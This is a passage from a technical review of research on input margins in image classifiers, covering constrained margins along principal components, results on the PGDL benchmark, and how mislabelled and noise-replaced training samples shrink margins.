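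Su et al. and Rozsa et al. compared existing ImageNet networks and reached opposite conclusions about whether more accurate networks are easier to fool, though both could be right about the networks they tested. Mouton concludes from the mixed PGDL results that the relationship between input margins and generalisation follows no general rule and depends on the dataset and the family of networks.

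### Where the nearest boundary point lies

One explanation for this inconsistency is that the nearest boundary point often lies in a direction in which real data hardly vary. Stutz and colleagues give the example of MNIST's border pixels, which are black in every training image. Training doesn't teach a network how to treat bright border pixels, so brightening them might change the predicted label. The distance to that change would be a poor measure of how the network handles real digits, because no real digit has a bright border.

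Mouton tested the idea with principal components. The first principal component of a dataset is the direction in which the samples vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such components, and any change to an image is a sum of movements along them.

For three networks in each of four PGDL tasks, Mouton found the nearest boundary points of 10,000 images and calculated how far each image moved along each principal component to reach the boundary. The top components, which together account for 70 per cent of the variance in the data, accounted for less than about 1 per cent of the total movement. This share is small partly because there are few top components, but images also moved further along individual components in the middle range than along individual top components. The lowest components, which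 account for 1 per cent of the variance, generally accounted for between 40 and 80 per cent of the movement.

The last figure probably overstates their importance, because Mouton adds up absolute distances. If an image moves by 1 along one component and by 0.05 along each of 100 others, those 100 account for 83 per cent of the summed distance but only 20 per cent of the squared Euclidean length. The finding about the top components is more reliable.

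### Margins in chosen directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins in chosen directions, using a version of DeepFool that moves a sample only in those directions. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 when samples could move only in three random directions perpendicular to it, which shows that the network's decisions depended almost entirely on the direction that separated the classes.

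For real images, they separated low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) from high frequencies (fine detail). Most of the variation in natural images is at low frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, the reverse of what the low-variance explanation seems to predict. On CIFAR-10, margins were much more even across frequencies.

These results may still be compatible with Mouton's. In one of the ImageNet measurements, the low-frequency group contains 64 patterns per colour channel, which probably include many directions of moderate variance as well as the top few principal components. But the results show that small margins are not confined to directions in which the data barely vary.

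Directions with small margins can also contain useful information. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the network's margins at those frequencies became large, and its accuracy on the original test images fell by about 3 points, so the fine detail had evidently helped a little. Mouton describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class it had been designed to produce. The network could still classify normal images, so the adversarial changes must have contained patterns that help to predict the class of normal images too.

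The frequency measurements may explain why adversarial training can enlarge margins without improving accuracy. On all three datasets, it increased margins most at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the network stopped using fine detail that an ordinary network uses, which increased its average margin but lost some useful information.

### The constrained margin

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel propose the constrained margin, which is the distance to the boundary measured only along the top principal components.

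The researchers first normalise the training images in the same way as for training the network, shift each input value so that its mean is zero, and compute the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of input values varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The researchers keep the $m$ unit-length components with the largest variances, $p_1, \dots, p_m$, without using the class labels.

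The search may then move a sample only to points of the form

$$\hat{x} = x + \beta_1 p_1 + \dots + \beta_m p_m$$

so it looks for $m$ numbers instead of 3,072. The image itself keeps all its detail, and only the change to it is restricted.

The Taylor estimate needs one adjustment. Let $P$ be the matrix whose rows are the $m$ components. Multiplying the gradient by $P$ projects it onto them, leaving only the slopes in the permitted directions. The estimated distance to the boundary with class $j$ is then

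$$\hat{d}_j(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert P\,(\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)) \rVert_2}$$

Projecting the gradient cannot lengthen it, so this estimate is at least as large as the ordinary one. If the slope in every permitted direction is zero, the estimate is infinite.

To measure the distance more exactly, the researchers use the projected estimate in their modified DeepFool with quarter steps, converting each step back into pixel values. The search usually ends after two to ten steps. A network's measure is the average distance over 5,000 correctly classified training images, or all of them if the dataset is smaller. Computing it takes one or two minutes per network on a single graphics processor.

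To choose $m$, the researchers plot the variance of each component in decreasing order on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, and they use the Kneedle algorithm to find the bend. This gave three to eight components for the PGDL datasets.

### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose mangoes soften as they turn brown, so that almost all the variation in colour $c$ and softness $s$ lies along the component $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Two classifiers correctly label a ripe mango with $c = 0.7$ and $s = 0.8$. The lead of "ripe" over "unripe" is $5c - 2$ for the first classifier, which uses only colour, and $3c + 4s - 3.3$ for the second.

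The first classifier gives a lead of 1.5. Its gradient is $(5, 0)$, with length 5, so the input margin is $1.5/5 = 0.3$. Projecting the gradient onto $p_1$ gives $5 \times 0.6 = 3$, so the constrained margin is $1.5/3 = 0.5$. The second classifier gives a lead of 2. Its gradient is $(3, 4)$, which already points along $p_1$, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

| Classifier | Lead | Gradient length | Input margin | Projected length | Constrained margin |
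|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Colour and softness | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |

The first classifier has the smaller input margin but the larger constrained margin. Its nearest boundary point is $(0.4, 0.8)$, a mango that is much greener but just as soft, and such mangoes hardly exist. Its boundary is farther away along the line where real mangoes lie, at $(0.4, 0.4)$.

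A mango at $(0.43, 0.44)$ lies on that line between the two boundaries. The first classifier labels it ripe and the second labels it unripe. The first, which has the larger constrained margin, is the better classifier if the mango is ripe, but its boundary is in the wrong place if the mango is unripe. The measure therefore relies on each class extending far along the main directions of variation.

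### Results on PGDL

The next table gives Mouton's averages over the eight PGDL tasks.

| Search method and score | Input margin | First hidden margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, $\tau$ | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DeepFool, $\tau$ | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Taylor, CMI | 4.1 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepFool, CMI | 5.7 | 16.7 | 28.1 |

*Input margins can predict generalization too* reports that $\tau$ increases from 0.24 for input margins to 0.66 for constrained margins, but the first value comes from a Taylor estimate and the second from a DeepFool search. The gain is still large when both use DeepFool, with constrained margins putting about 83 per cent of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with about 60 per cent for input margins.

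The advantage of constrained margins over hidden margins depends much more on the search method. Their CMI scores are almost equal with the Taylor estimate, and constrained margins score clearly higher only with DeepFool. More exact distances barely improved the results for input and hidden margins. A likely reason is that constrained boundary points are farther from the image, where the Taylor estimate is less accurate.

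Constrained margins also compare well with measures that do not use margins. The next table includes the competition's winning entry and a later measure by Schiff and colleagues, which tracks how a network's accuracy on the training images falls as the images are increasingly altered.

| Task and training data | Constrained margin: $\tau$ | Constrained margin: CMI | Winning entry: CMI | Schiff and colleagues: CMI |
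|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2: SVHN | 0.86 | 50.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| 4: CINIC-10 | 0.66 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| 5: CINIC-10 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.3 |
| 6: Oxford flowers | 0.80 | 30.7 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| 7: Oxford pets | 0.51 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 8: FashionMNIST | 0.60 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 51.5 | 25.9 | 33.2 |
| Average, Tasks 6–9 | | 27.2 | 22.9 | 24.2 |

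The lead on the held-out tasks is modest and comes largely from Task 9. But the measure was developed without those tasks, and its average CMI is almost the same on them as on the development tasks, whereas the scores of earlier margin methods fell by more than half.

Mouton also checked whether the choice of directions matters. For Tasks 1 and 6, he measured margins along successive groups of ten components. The first ten gave the best rankings and clearly beat ten random components, while some later groups gave negative correlations. As he added more components, the correlation fell towards that of the ordinary input margin. Both experiments support the low-variance explanation, although Mouton chose Tasks 1 and 6 because constrained margins had improved so much on input margins there.

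For a CIFAR-10 network and a FashionMNIST network, the ordinary boundary points were indistinguishable from the original images, while the constrained ones had visible changes, such as blacked-out areas or different colours. In one example, a faint shoe appeared over a pair of trousers at the boundary with the class "ankle boot".

### Where constrained margins fail

Mouton's granulated scores measure how well constrained margins predict the effect of each hyperparameter. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores on a single task.

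| Hyperparameter | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.68 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Batch size | 0.60 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Depth | 0.58 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| Width | 0.57 | 0.13 to 0.88 |
| Weight decay | 0.52 | −0.13 to 1.00 |

On average, margins along the directions in which data vary predict generalisation far better than raw input margins, especially across changes in learning rate and batch size. However, there is no hyperparameter for which they are reliable on every task. The score for depth also doesn't show that, in Task 1, the relationship between margin and accuracy differs between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six. The same margin can therefore correspond to different accuracies at different depths.

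The worst results are on Task 5, where even ordinary input margins rank the networks better. The Task 5 networks are almost identical to those in Task 4 and use the same data. The main difference is that they lack batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Mouton could not establish why this should matter, and could not check its effect on other tasks because the organisers' records do not show which of them used it.

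The Task 5 results also cast doubt on the method for choosing $m$. With the Taylor estimate, constrained margins ranked that task's networks best with 270 components, reaching a $\tau$ of 0.40, whereas two to five components were best for the other development tasks. Kneedle picks $m$ from the bend in the variance curve, which depends only on the data, so it gives the same $m$ for Tasks 4 and 5 even though their networks appear to need different values. The researchers also chose Kneedle after studying the development tasks, so the held-out tasks are the fairer test.

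Principal components describe only crudely where real images lie, because they define the same flat directions for every image, while the region that real images occupy is probably curved. A method that follows the curve might predict generalisation better, but Mouton points out that it is unclear how to combine such a method with the Taylor estimate or DeepFool. He also suggests using constrained margins as a training objective. This may not work, because a measure that predicts accuracy may stop doing so once models are trained to increase that measure.

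The directions in which data vary most may be unrelated to the classes. Mouton constructs a dataset in which the first input value is 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the other values are random noise. A classifier that uses only the first value is always correct, and its input margin is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first principal component lies along the first value, and the constrained margin is also 1. If the standard deviation is 10, the top components consist almost entirely of noise. Moving a sample along them barely changes the classifier's output, so the constrained margin becomes enormous, however close the classes are.

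Mouton argues that natural images do not usually behave like this, because constrained margins work well on most of the PGDL tasks. Those tasks use small pictures of objects, animals, clothing and digits, so they are weaker evidence about images such as medical scans, where the sign of a disease may be a small detail and most of the variation may come from differences between patients.

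## What mislabelled and noise-replaced training samples do to margins

Constrained margins change the directions of measurement, but researchers still average them over training samples. Theunissen and colleagues tested whether such an average describes individual samples well. They corrupted part of the training set, trained networks on it, and measured the margins of clean and corrupted samples separately.

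### The networks and their training sets

The researchers used a clean version of each training set, a version with some wrong labels, and a version in which noise replaced some images but the labels stayed the same. They corrupted 20 per cent of the 55,000 training digits in MNIST. In CIFAR-10 they corrupted 10 per cent of the 45,000 training images, because fitting 20 per cent would have required much larger networks. They set aside 5,000 uncorrupted images from each dataset to measure error on unseen data.

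The MNIST networks had a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers with $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ channels, where $k$ ranged from 10 to 64. For each training set, the researchers trained networks of 11 sizes, with three random initialisations per size. They left out weight decay, dropout and early stopping so that the networks could fit the corrupted samples. All the networks interpolated their training data except the smallest ones trained on wrong labels, whose training error stayed below 6 per cent.

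Larger networks made fewer errors on unseen images with every version of the training set. Wrong labels increased the error on both datasets. Noise images barely changed it on MNIST but noticeably increased it on CIFAR-10.

### Margins by type of sample

For each network, Theunissen and colleagues measured the input margins of 10,000 random training samples by constrained optimisation. They included a sample only if the network predicted its training label. The margin of a frog picture mislabelled "ship" is therefore the distance to the point where the network stops classifying it as "ship".

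The average margin tended to grow with network size for every type of sample. Larger networks also generalised better, so the average margin correctly ranked networks that shared a training set by generalisation. This is an easy test, since only the size varied. Raw input margins also did best on the PGDL networks for width, compared with the other hyperparameters.

The sample types differed a lot from each other. The next table compares them with clean samples in networks trained only on clean data.

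| Type of sample | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, in networks with noise images | Smaller in small networks, the same in large ones | Almost the same |
| Clean, in networks with wrong labels | Much smaller | Much smaller |
| Noise images | Smaller, but larger than either type in networks with wrong labels | About as small as for mislabelled samples |
| Mislabelled samples | Smallest of all | Very small |

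Mislabelled samples and noise images both had smaller margins than the clean samples in the same network. Wrong labels also changed the clean samples' margins considerably, while noise images had little effect on them except in small MNIST networks, perhaps because fitting the noise used up capacity. Theunissen and colleagues suspect that training puts little pressure on the network to enlarge the noise images' margins because these images are so far from all the other samples.

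On MNIST, the networks with wrong labels needed 1,000 passes through the data to fit them, while the others trained for only 100. The longer training probably does not explain the smaller margins, because margins usually grow as training continues. Wrong labels also shrank the clean samples' margins on CIFAR-10, where all the networks trained for 500 passes.

Margins were smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions to MNIST's 784 and distances tend to be larger in higher-dimensional spaces. Theunissen and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between CIFAR-10's classes. The networks trained on the two datasets also had different designs, so the data may not be the only cause.

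### Skewed distributions

Most of the margin distributions were skewed to the right, with many small margins and a long tail of large ones, so the mean overstates the typical margin. The skew was stronger on CIFAR-10, especially in networks trained on mislabelled samples.

Ranking networks by mean margin can give a different order from ranking them by median margin. Suppose 90 per cent of one network's samples have a margin of 0.4 and the rest have a margin of 2.4, while all of a second network's samples have a margin of 0.5. The first network has the higher mean, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second has the higher median, 0.5 to 0.4.

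The noise images in MNIST were an exception. Their margins were roughly normally distributed with little spread in networks of every size. The margins of the mislabelled digits had a similar distribution in the smallest networks, but varied much more in larger networks, where some were far below the median.

### The maximum possible margin

Theunissen and colleagues explain the effect of wrong labels using the distance between samples with different labels. A sample's maximum possible margin is its distance to the nearest training sample with a different label. If the network classifies both samples as labelled, the straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so neither margin can exceed the distance between them.

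The two samples also have to share this distance. Let $D$ be the distance between samples $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose the line from $x_1$ to $x_2$ first meets the boundary after a distance $t$. Then

$$m_{\text{in}}(x_1) + m_{\text{in}}(x_2) \le t + (D - t) = D$$

so the two margins cannot both exceed $D/2$. If the samples are 2 apart and the boundary is 0.7 from the first, the margins are at most 0.7 and 1.3. One sample can have a margin of almost 2, but only if the other has a margin close to zero. (If the line also passes through the region of a third class, even less distance remains for the two samples.)

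A wrong label usually reduces a sample's maximum possible margin, which is the distance to the nearest sample with a different label. Suppose a handwritten "3" is labelled "7". Most of the digits near it are other 3s, so its maximum possible margin falls to the distance to the nearest correctly labelled 3. The wrong label can also lower the maximum possible margin of correctly labelled 3s nearby. If a correctly labelled digit's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its own class and 20 per cent of labels are wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten is mislabelled is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent.

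This also suggests why mislabelled samples have smaller margins than clean ones. Nearly every neighbour of the mislabelled 3 has a different label, but only about a fifth of a clean 3's neighbours do.

To check the explanation, the researchers calculated the maximum possible margins of 10,000 training samples before and after corrupting the labels. On MNIST, the wrong labels greatly lowered this limit for many samples, both clean and mislabelled. The researchers also examined the 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled digits with the smallest margins in one of the largest MNIST networks, and found that these digits tended to be relatively close to each other.

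On CIFAR-10, the limit fell only slightly for most samples, partly because only 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Mouton also suspects that Euclidean distance measures visual similarity less well for CIFAR-10 photographs than for centred digits without a background. A photograph's nearest neighbour may already belong to another class, in which case a wrong label nearby makes little difference.

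### How little the limit explains

Mouton tested the explanation more directly by plotting each sample's measured margin against its maximum possible margin, for the largest network trained with wrong labels on each dataset. In a linear fit, the maximum possible margin accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in measured margins on MNIST ($R^2 = 0.171$) and 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.106$).

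A low $R^2$ does not by itself show whether the maximum possible margin limits the measured margins, because it can limit some samples while others stay far below it. On MNIST, the relationship was strongest for samples with a maximum possible margin below 2. But the measured margins were about a tenth of the maximum, so most samples had room for a much larger margin.

The proximity explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results less well. Wrong labels barely changed the maximum possible margins of most samples, yet they made the clean samples' margins much smaller. Mouton accepts that other characteristics of the samples or the network must also matter.

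If a classifier fits all its training samples, each sample's margin can be at most the distance to the nearest sample with a different label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample, gives every sample at least half this maximum. At the boundary point nearest to a sample, some training sample with a different label is at least as close as the sample itself, so the two samples are at most twice the margin apart. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) used this classifier as a large-margin comparison on a two-dimensional dataset of small clusters. Ordinary neural networks drew much simpler boundaries, which passed closer to the samples.

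Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, give one reason why a margin of half the distance to the nearest sample of another class may be too much to expect. A blend of several images from another class can be closer to a sample than any one of those images. If the blend also belongs to the other class, the boundary has to run between it and the sample. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the smallest distance between two images of different classes is 2.751, half of which is 1.375, but one image is only 0.578 from a blend of another class's images. But on MNIST, no digit is closer to such a blend than half its distance to the nearest digit of that class, so blends cannot explain the small margins there.

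### Why wrong labels affect clean samples at all

Researchers had already argued that fitting wrong labels must create small margins, because mislabelled samples lie close to correctly labelled ones. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that, with enough data and any amount of label noise, an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer somewhere near every point in the data's region. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, calculated how much data this takes.

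Suppose $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ cover a region of input space, so that any two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart. If the classifier fits a mislabelled training sample in a ball, every point in that ball is within $\rho$ of a wrong answer. If one ball contains a thousandth of the data and 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the chance that a training set of 50,000 has no mislabelled sample in that ball is about $e^{-5}$, or less than 1 per cent.

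The theorem extends this argument to many balls at once. Let $\mu$ be the share of the data that falls in the region, $\eta$ the share of wrong labels and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. If the number of training samples $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta} \log \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, for every classifier that fits the training set, at least a share $\mu/4$ of all new samples lie within $\rho$ of a wrong answer.

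The difficulty is that $N$ is very large. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, covering the space of all MNIST-sized images takes about $10^{784}$ balls, while real networks already show the effect with 50,000 images. Actual digits occupy only a small part of that space, so covering them takes fewer balls. But Paleka and Sanyal found that a similar correction could not account for the size of the effect on CIFAR-10.

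A better proof cannot remove the problem without further assumptions either. In one high-dimensional example, the samples are so far apart that a classifier can fit every wrong label by giving each mislabelled sample a tiny region of its own, which leaves nearly every other margin intact.

Networks evidently don't fit wrong labels in this economical way. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate what may happen using data that lie along a line, where the region with the wrong label is narrow on the line but widens above it, like a T. Clean samples beneath the crossbar are then close to the boundary in a direction in which the data do not vary. This would agree with Mouton's finding that samples move mostly in low-variance directions to reach the boundary. It would also explain how a wrong label can shrink the margins of samples that are not especially close to it. However, the illustration does not show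 that trained networks have this shape.

### Test accuracy and margins respond differently

Clean test images also end up closer to the boundary when a network fits wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different shares of random labels, then measured test error with and without an attack that could change each pixel by a limited amount. As the share of random labels grew, test error rose sharply under attack but much more slowly without it.

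A simpler experiment shows that the damage comes from fitting the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a "0" and one of a "1", made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. With little noise, the images of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it remained accurate even under adversarial attack. With more noise, the images differed enough for the network to fit every label. At one noise level, with some proportions of wrong labels, the ordinary test error stayed close to zero but the error under attack rose considerably.

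A network that fits some wrong labels can have much smaller margins than one trained on clean data and still classify new images almost as well, so margins can exaggerate how much wrong labels harm accuracy.

The kind of labelling error matters too. Theunissen and colleagues chose wrong labels at random, but people tend to mislabel unusual or ambiguous images. Paleka and Sanyal trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9 per cent of which were wrong. Under adversarial attack, this network was almost as accurate as one trained on clean labels, and clearly more accurate than one trained with the same share of random errors. The mislabelled images were less typical of their classes than the average image, so their wrong labels probably affected fewer other images. Experiments with random label errors may therefore overstate how much ordinary labelling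 mistakes reduce margins.

### Hidden margins

Hidden margins predict generalisation better than raw input margins, so Mouton checked whether corruption affects them in the same way. He used the Taylor estimate, normalised the margins by total variance and, for CIFAR-10, averaged them over the convolutional layers.

The types of sample ranked in mostly the same order by hidden margin as by input margin. On CIFAR-10, noise images had even smaller hidden margins than mislabelled samples, although the two had similar input margins. In the smallest MNIST networks, noise images had slightly smaller hidden margins than clean samples did in networks trained on mislabelled data. Unusual samples therefore lower the average hidden margin too.

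On CIFAR-10, hidden margins grew with network size, as input margins did. On MNIST, normalised hidden margins shrank as width increased, so their average would rank the networks in the wrong order even without corrupted samples.

### How the mix of samples changes the average

Different types of sample have different margins, so the average margin depends on how many of each type the training set contains. The invented example below compares three networks that fit their training data perfectly.

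| Network | Training set | Margin of clean samples | Margin of noise images | Average margin | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 1.0 | none | 1.00 | 2 |
| B | 20% noise images | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 2 |
| C | Clean | 0.9 | none | 0.90 | 3 |

Networks A and B are equally accurate, but the noise images reduce B's average to $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$. The average then ranks B below C, although B makes fewer errors. If we used only clean samples, A and B would tie at 1.0 and C would correctly come last. But researchers may not know which samples are unusual.

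Theunissen and colleagues conclude that the small margins of noise images wrongly indicate poor generalisation. The MNIST results support this, because noise images lowered the average margin without noticeably raising the error. The CIFAR-10 results support it less strongly, because noise images also made those networks less accurate. With wrong labels, margins and accuracy fall together on both datasets, so a lower average margin does correspond to worse generalisation.

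An average is most useful when all the networks have fitted the same training samples and the margins of the different sample types rise and fall together across networks. Otherwise, a network can have a higher average despite smaller clean margins. For example, a fourth network with the same share of noise images as B, but margins of 0.95 for clean samples and 0.6 for noise images, would average 0.88, compared with B's 0.86. In the corruption experiments, the margins of the different types did roughly move together as the networks grew, but those experiments did not vary the optimiser, regularisation or depth.

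Differences in training accuracy can also distort the average, because researchers usually leave out misclassified samples. Suppose a network has the same margins as B but misclassifies half of its noise images. With those images excluded, the average rises from 0.86 to 0.92 only because the network fitted less of its data.

Adversarial training can have this effect. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST and found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them. The adversarially trained network still fitted most of its roughly 9,000 random labels, so few samples would be omitted here, but more would be omitted for a network that fitted fewer wrong labels.

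Small random subsets also introduce error. If 20 per cent of the training samples are noise images, their share in a subset of 100 typically varies by 4 percentage points. This changes B's average by about 0.03, nearly as much as the difference between B and C. In a subset of 10,000, B's average changes by only about 0.003. Measuring the same samples in every network avoids this problem if the networks have the same training set.

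The networks within each PGDL task largely meet these conditions, but raw input margins still ranked many of them poorly. Differences in the mix of samples are therefore probably not the main reason for those failures, though they are an additional problem for margin averages.

### Whether every margin should count equally

One theory predicts that in large networks with batch normalisation and weight decay, all output margins eventually become equal. The mix of samples would then no longer affect the average margin. The theory builds on neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activations for all training samples of a class converge to the same point late in training.

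*Distribution of Classification Margins* tested the prediction with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using output margins divided by the size of the weights. The margins became more equal over time only when training included both batch normalisation and weight decay, and even then they were still far from equal after 200 passes through the data. Theunissen and colleagues used no weight decay, so the theory does not predict equal margins for their networks.

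Equal margins would not guarantee good generalisation either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* also suggests that samples with small margins matter most late in training. After a network had fitted all 50,000 training images, the researchers removed those with the largest margins and continued training until only 200 images remained. Test accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points with the best training settings and by as much as 25 points with others. The network had already learned from all 50,000 images, so this result does not mean that 200 would have been enough from the start.

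Whether a training sample has a small margin depends partly on the sample and partly on the training run. The researchers trained two similar networks to tell cars from birds, with different random starting weights, and compared the 200 training images with the smallest margins in each. About 63 per cent of these images were the same. Only about 2 per cent would have matched by chance, since there were 10,000 training images, so some images are clearly more likely than others to lie near the boundary. But over a third differed, even though the two networks had similar test errors of 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. Averaging only the smallest margins, or giving them more weight, would therefore emphasise partly different images in each network.

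## Why margins stop growing for samples far from the training data

In the MNIST experiments of Theunissen and colleagues, each noise image was at least about 10 units from the nearest training sample with a different label, so a boundary halfway between the two would have given it a margin of 5 or more. The actual boundaries were much closer to the noise images. Their margins were nearly equal to one another and smaller than those of the clean digits in the same networks.

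A rough calculation shows why these images are so far from the training data. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Two noise images differ independently in each of 784 pixels, so they are typically $\sqrt{784 \times 2 \times 0.31^2} \approx 12$ apart, and a noise image is about as far from a real digit. For noise images of equal contrast, this distance varies by only about 2.5 per cent.

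### The proposed explanation

Theunissen and colleagues suggest that training provides little incentive to enlarge these margins beyond some maximum that depends on the network. They call this speculation and admit that their argument is weaker here than for wrong labels. Mouton repeats the idea in his thesis, adding that the incentive disappears once the network has memorised the noise images and that the hypothesis needs further investigation.

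Both works cite the small spread of the noise images' margins as support. This is weak evidence, because the noise images are statistically alike and roughly equally far from everything else, so their margins would be similar under almost any explanation.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. Replacing photographs with noise increased their maximum possible margins much less than on MNIST, yet these noise images had margins about as small as those of mislabelled samples. Mouton suspects that they are less remote than the MNIST noise images, so other samples may restrict their margins. That is plausible, but it means that a sample can have a small margin because it is close to other samples or because it is far from them. The hypothesis is compatible with almost any result unless it specifies the distance at which one effect replaces the other.

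Mouton's thesis leaves open why some samples have smaller margins than others. He suggests that margins may depend on how close samples are along the middle and lowest principal components, the directions in which the nearest boundary points usually lie. This probably doesn't explain the margins of noise images. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so two noise images are about 8.8 apart along any 400 perpendicular directions and 4.4 apart along any 100. They would be close together only if the network relied on very few directions. Along ten, the typical distance is 1.4.

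### Updates fade for every sample

The idea of a missing incentive can be made more precise by looking at the loss function. Take two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the logit of class $+1$ minus that of class $-1$. A sample with label $y$ then has the output margin $m = y f(x)$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. As with the exponential loss, the sample's pull on the weights fades as its output margin grows:

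$$\text{weight of the sample} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This weight is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.007 at $m = 5$. Once the network has fitted a noise image well, that image has almost no further influence on training.

However, a clean digit with an output margin of 5 has the same tiny weight. The loss also depends only on the output margin, so training doesn't directly reward a larger input margin for any sample.

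The difference must come from the effect of other samples. One small step of gradient descent changes the network's output at a point $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta \sum_i \frac{y_i}{1+e^{m_i}}\, K(x, x_i) \qquad\quad K(x, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over the training samples. $K$ is large when the outputs at two inputs depend on the weights in similar ways.

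Suppose a clean digit has 200 neighbours of the same class, each with an output margin of 5 and a $K$ half as large as the digit's own. Together the neighbours contribute $200 \times 0.5 \times 0.0067 = 0.67$, about 100 times the digit's own contribution of 0.0067. They also raise the output at points around the digit, which can push the boundary away from the digit. A noise image has no such neighbours. Other noise images may affect it slightly, but their labels are unrelated to its own, so their effects should largely cancel.

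### An isolated sample in a kernel classifier

A classifier built from Gaussian bumps shows how isolation alone can keep a margin small. Suppose it gives the value $-1$ everywhere except near a single training sample $x_0$ with the label $+1$. To fit that sample, it adds a bump of width $s$:

$$f(x) = -1 + 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The boundary, where $f(x) = 0$, is at a distance of $s\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18s$ from the sample, so the width of the bump determines the margin. If $s = 1$, the margin is 1.18 whether the nearest other sample is 10 or 1,000 units away.

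Further training could make the bump taller, but this moves the boundary very little. Raising the value at $x_0$ from 1 to 10 only increases the margin from $1.18s$ to $2.19s$. A margin of $5s$ would require a value of about 268,000, but the sample's weight in training has already fallen to 0.007 at a value of 5. A margin can therefore seem to stop growing even though a larger output margin would still lower the loss.

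Neighbours with the same label can increase the margin of $x_0$, but only in the directions where they lie. If they fill the region around $x_0$ out to $3s$, the boundary must lie beyond them. If they are all on one line and the classifier fits each of them with a value of exactly 1, the boundary is still only $1.18s$ from $x_0$ at right angles to that line. Real digits occupy a thin part of input space, so the example does not fully explain why they have larger margins than noise images.

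This illustration doesn't prove anything about deep networks, because ReLU networks have no fixed bump width and a change to one weight can affect their output over a large region. The MNIST results also conflict with a simple version of the picture. With ten labels, about a tenth of the noise images should by chance have the label that the network would give their surroundings anyway. These images wouldn't need a bump and should have much larger margins. But Theunissen and colleagues found a narrow, roughly normal distribution of margins, which makes such a group unlikely.

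### Many isolated samples in one network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a result about two-layer networks trained on samples that are far apart (almost at right angles to one another). Under the theorem's conditions, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a network in which a very small change to any training sample can reverse its predicted label, even though more robust networks exist. The same change works for every network that training might converge to.

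A linear classifier gives a simple idea of how this can happen. Take $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and all exactly at right angles to one another. The linear classifier with the largest margin adds up the points, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as its weight vector. Every point then has the same margin:

$$m_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 784 dimensions, any two points are about 39.6 apart. The linear classifier gives each point a margin of 4 when there are 49 points and 1 when there are 784. A nearest-neighbour classifier would give every point a margin of at least 19.8. The linear classifier's margins are small because one weight vector has to fit every point, so a small step against that vector reduces all the output margins at once.

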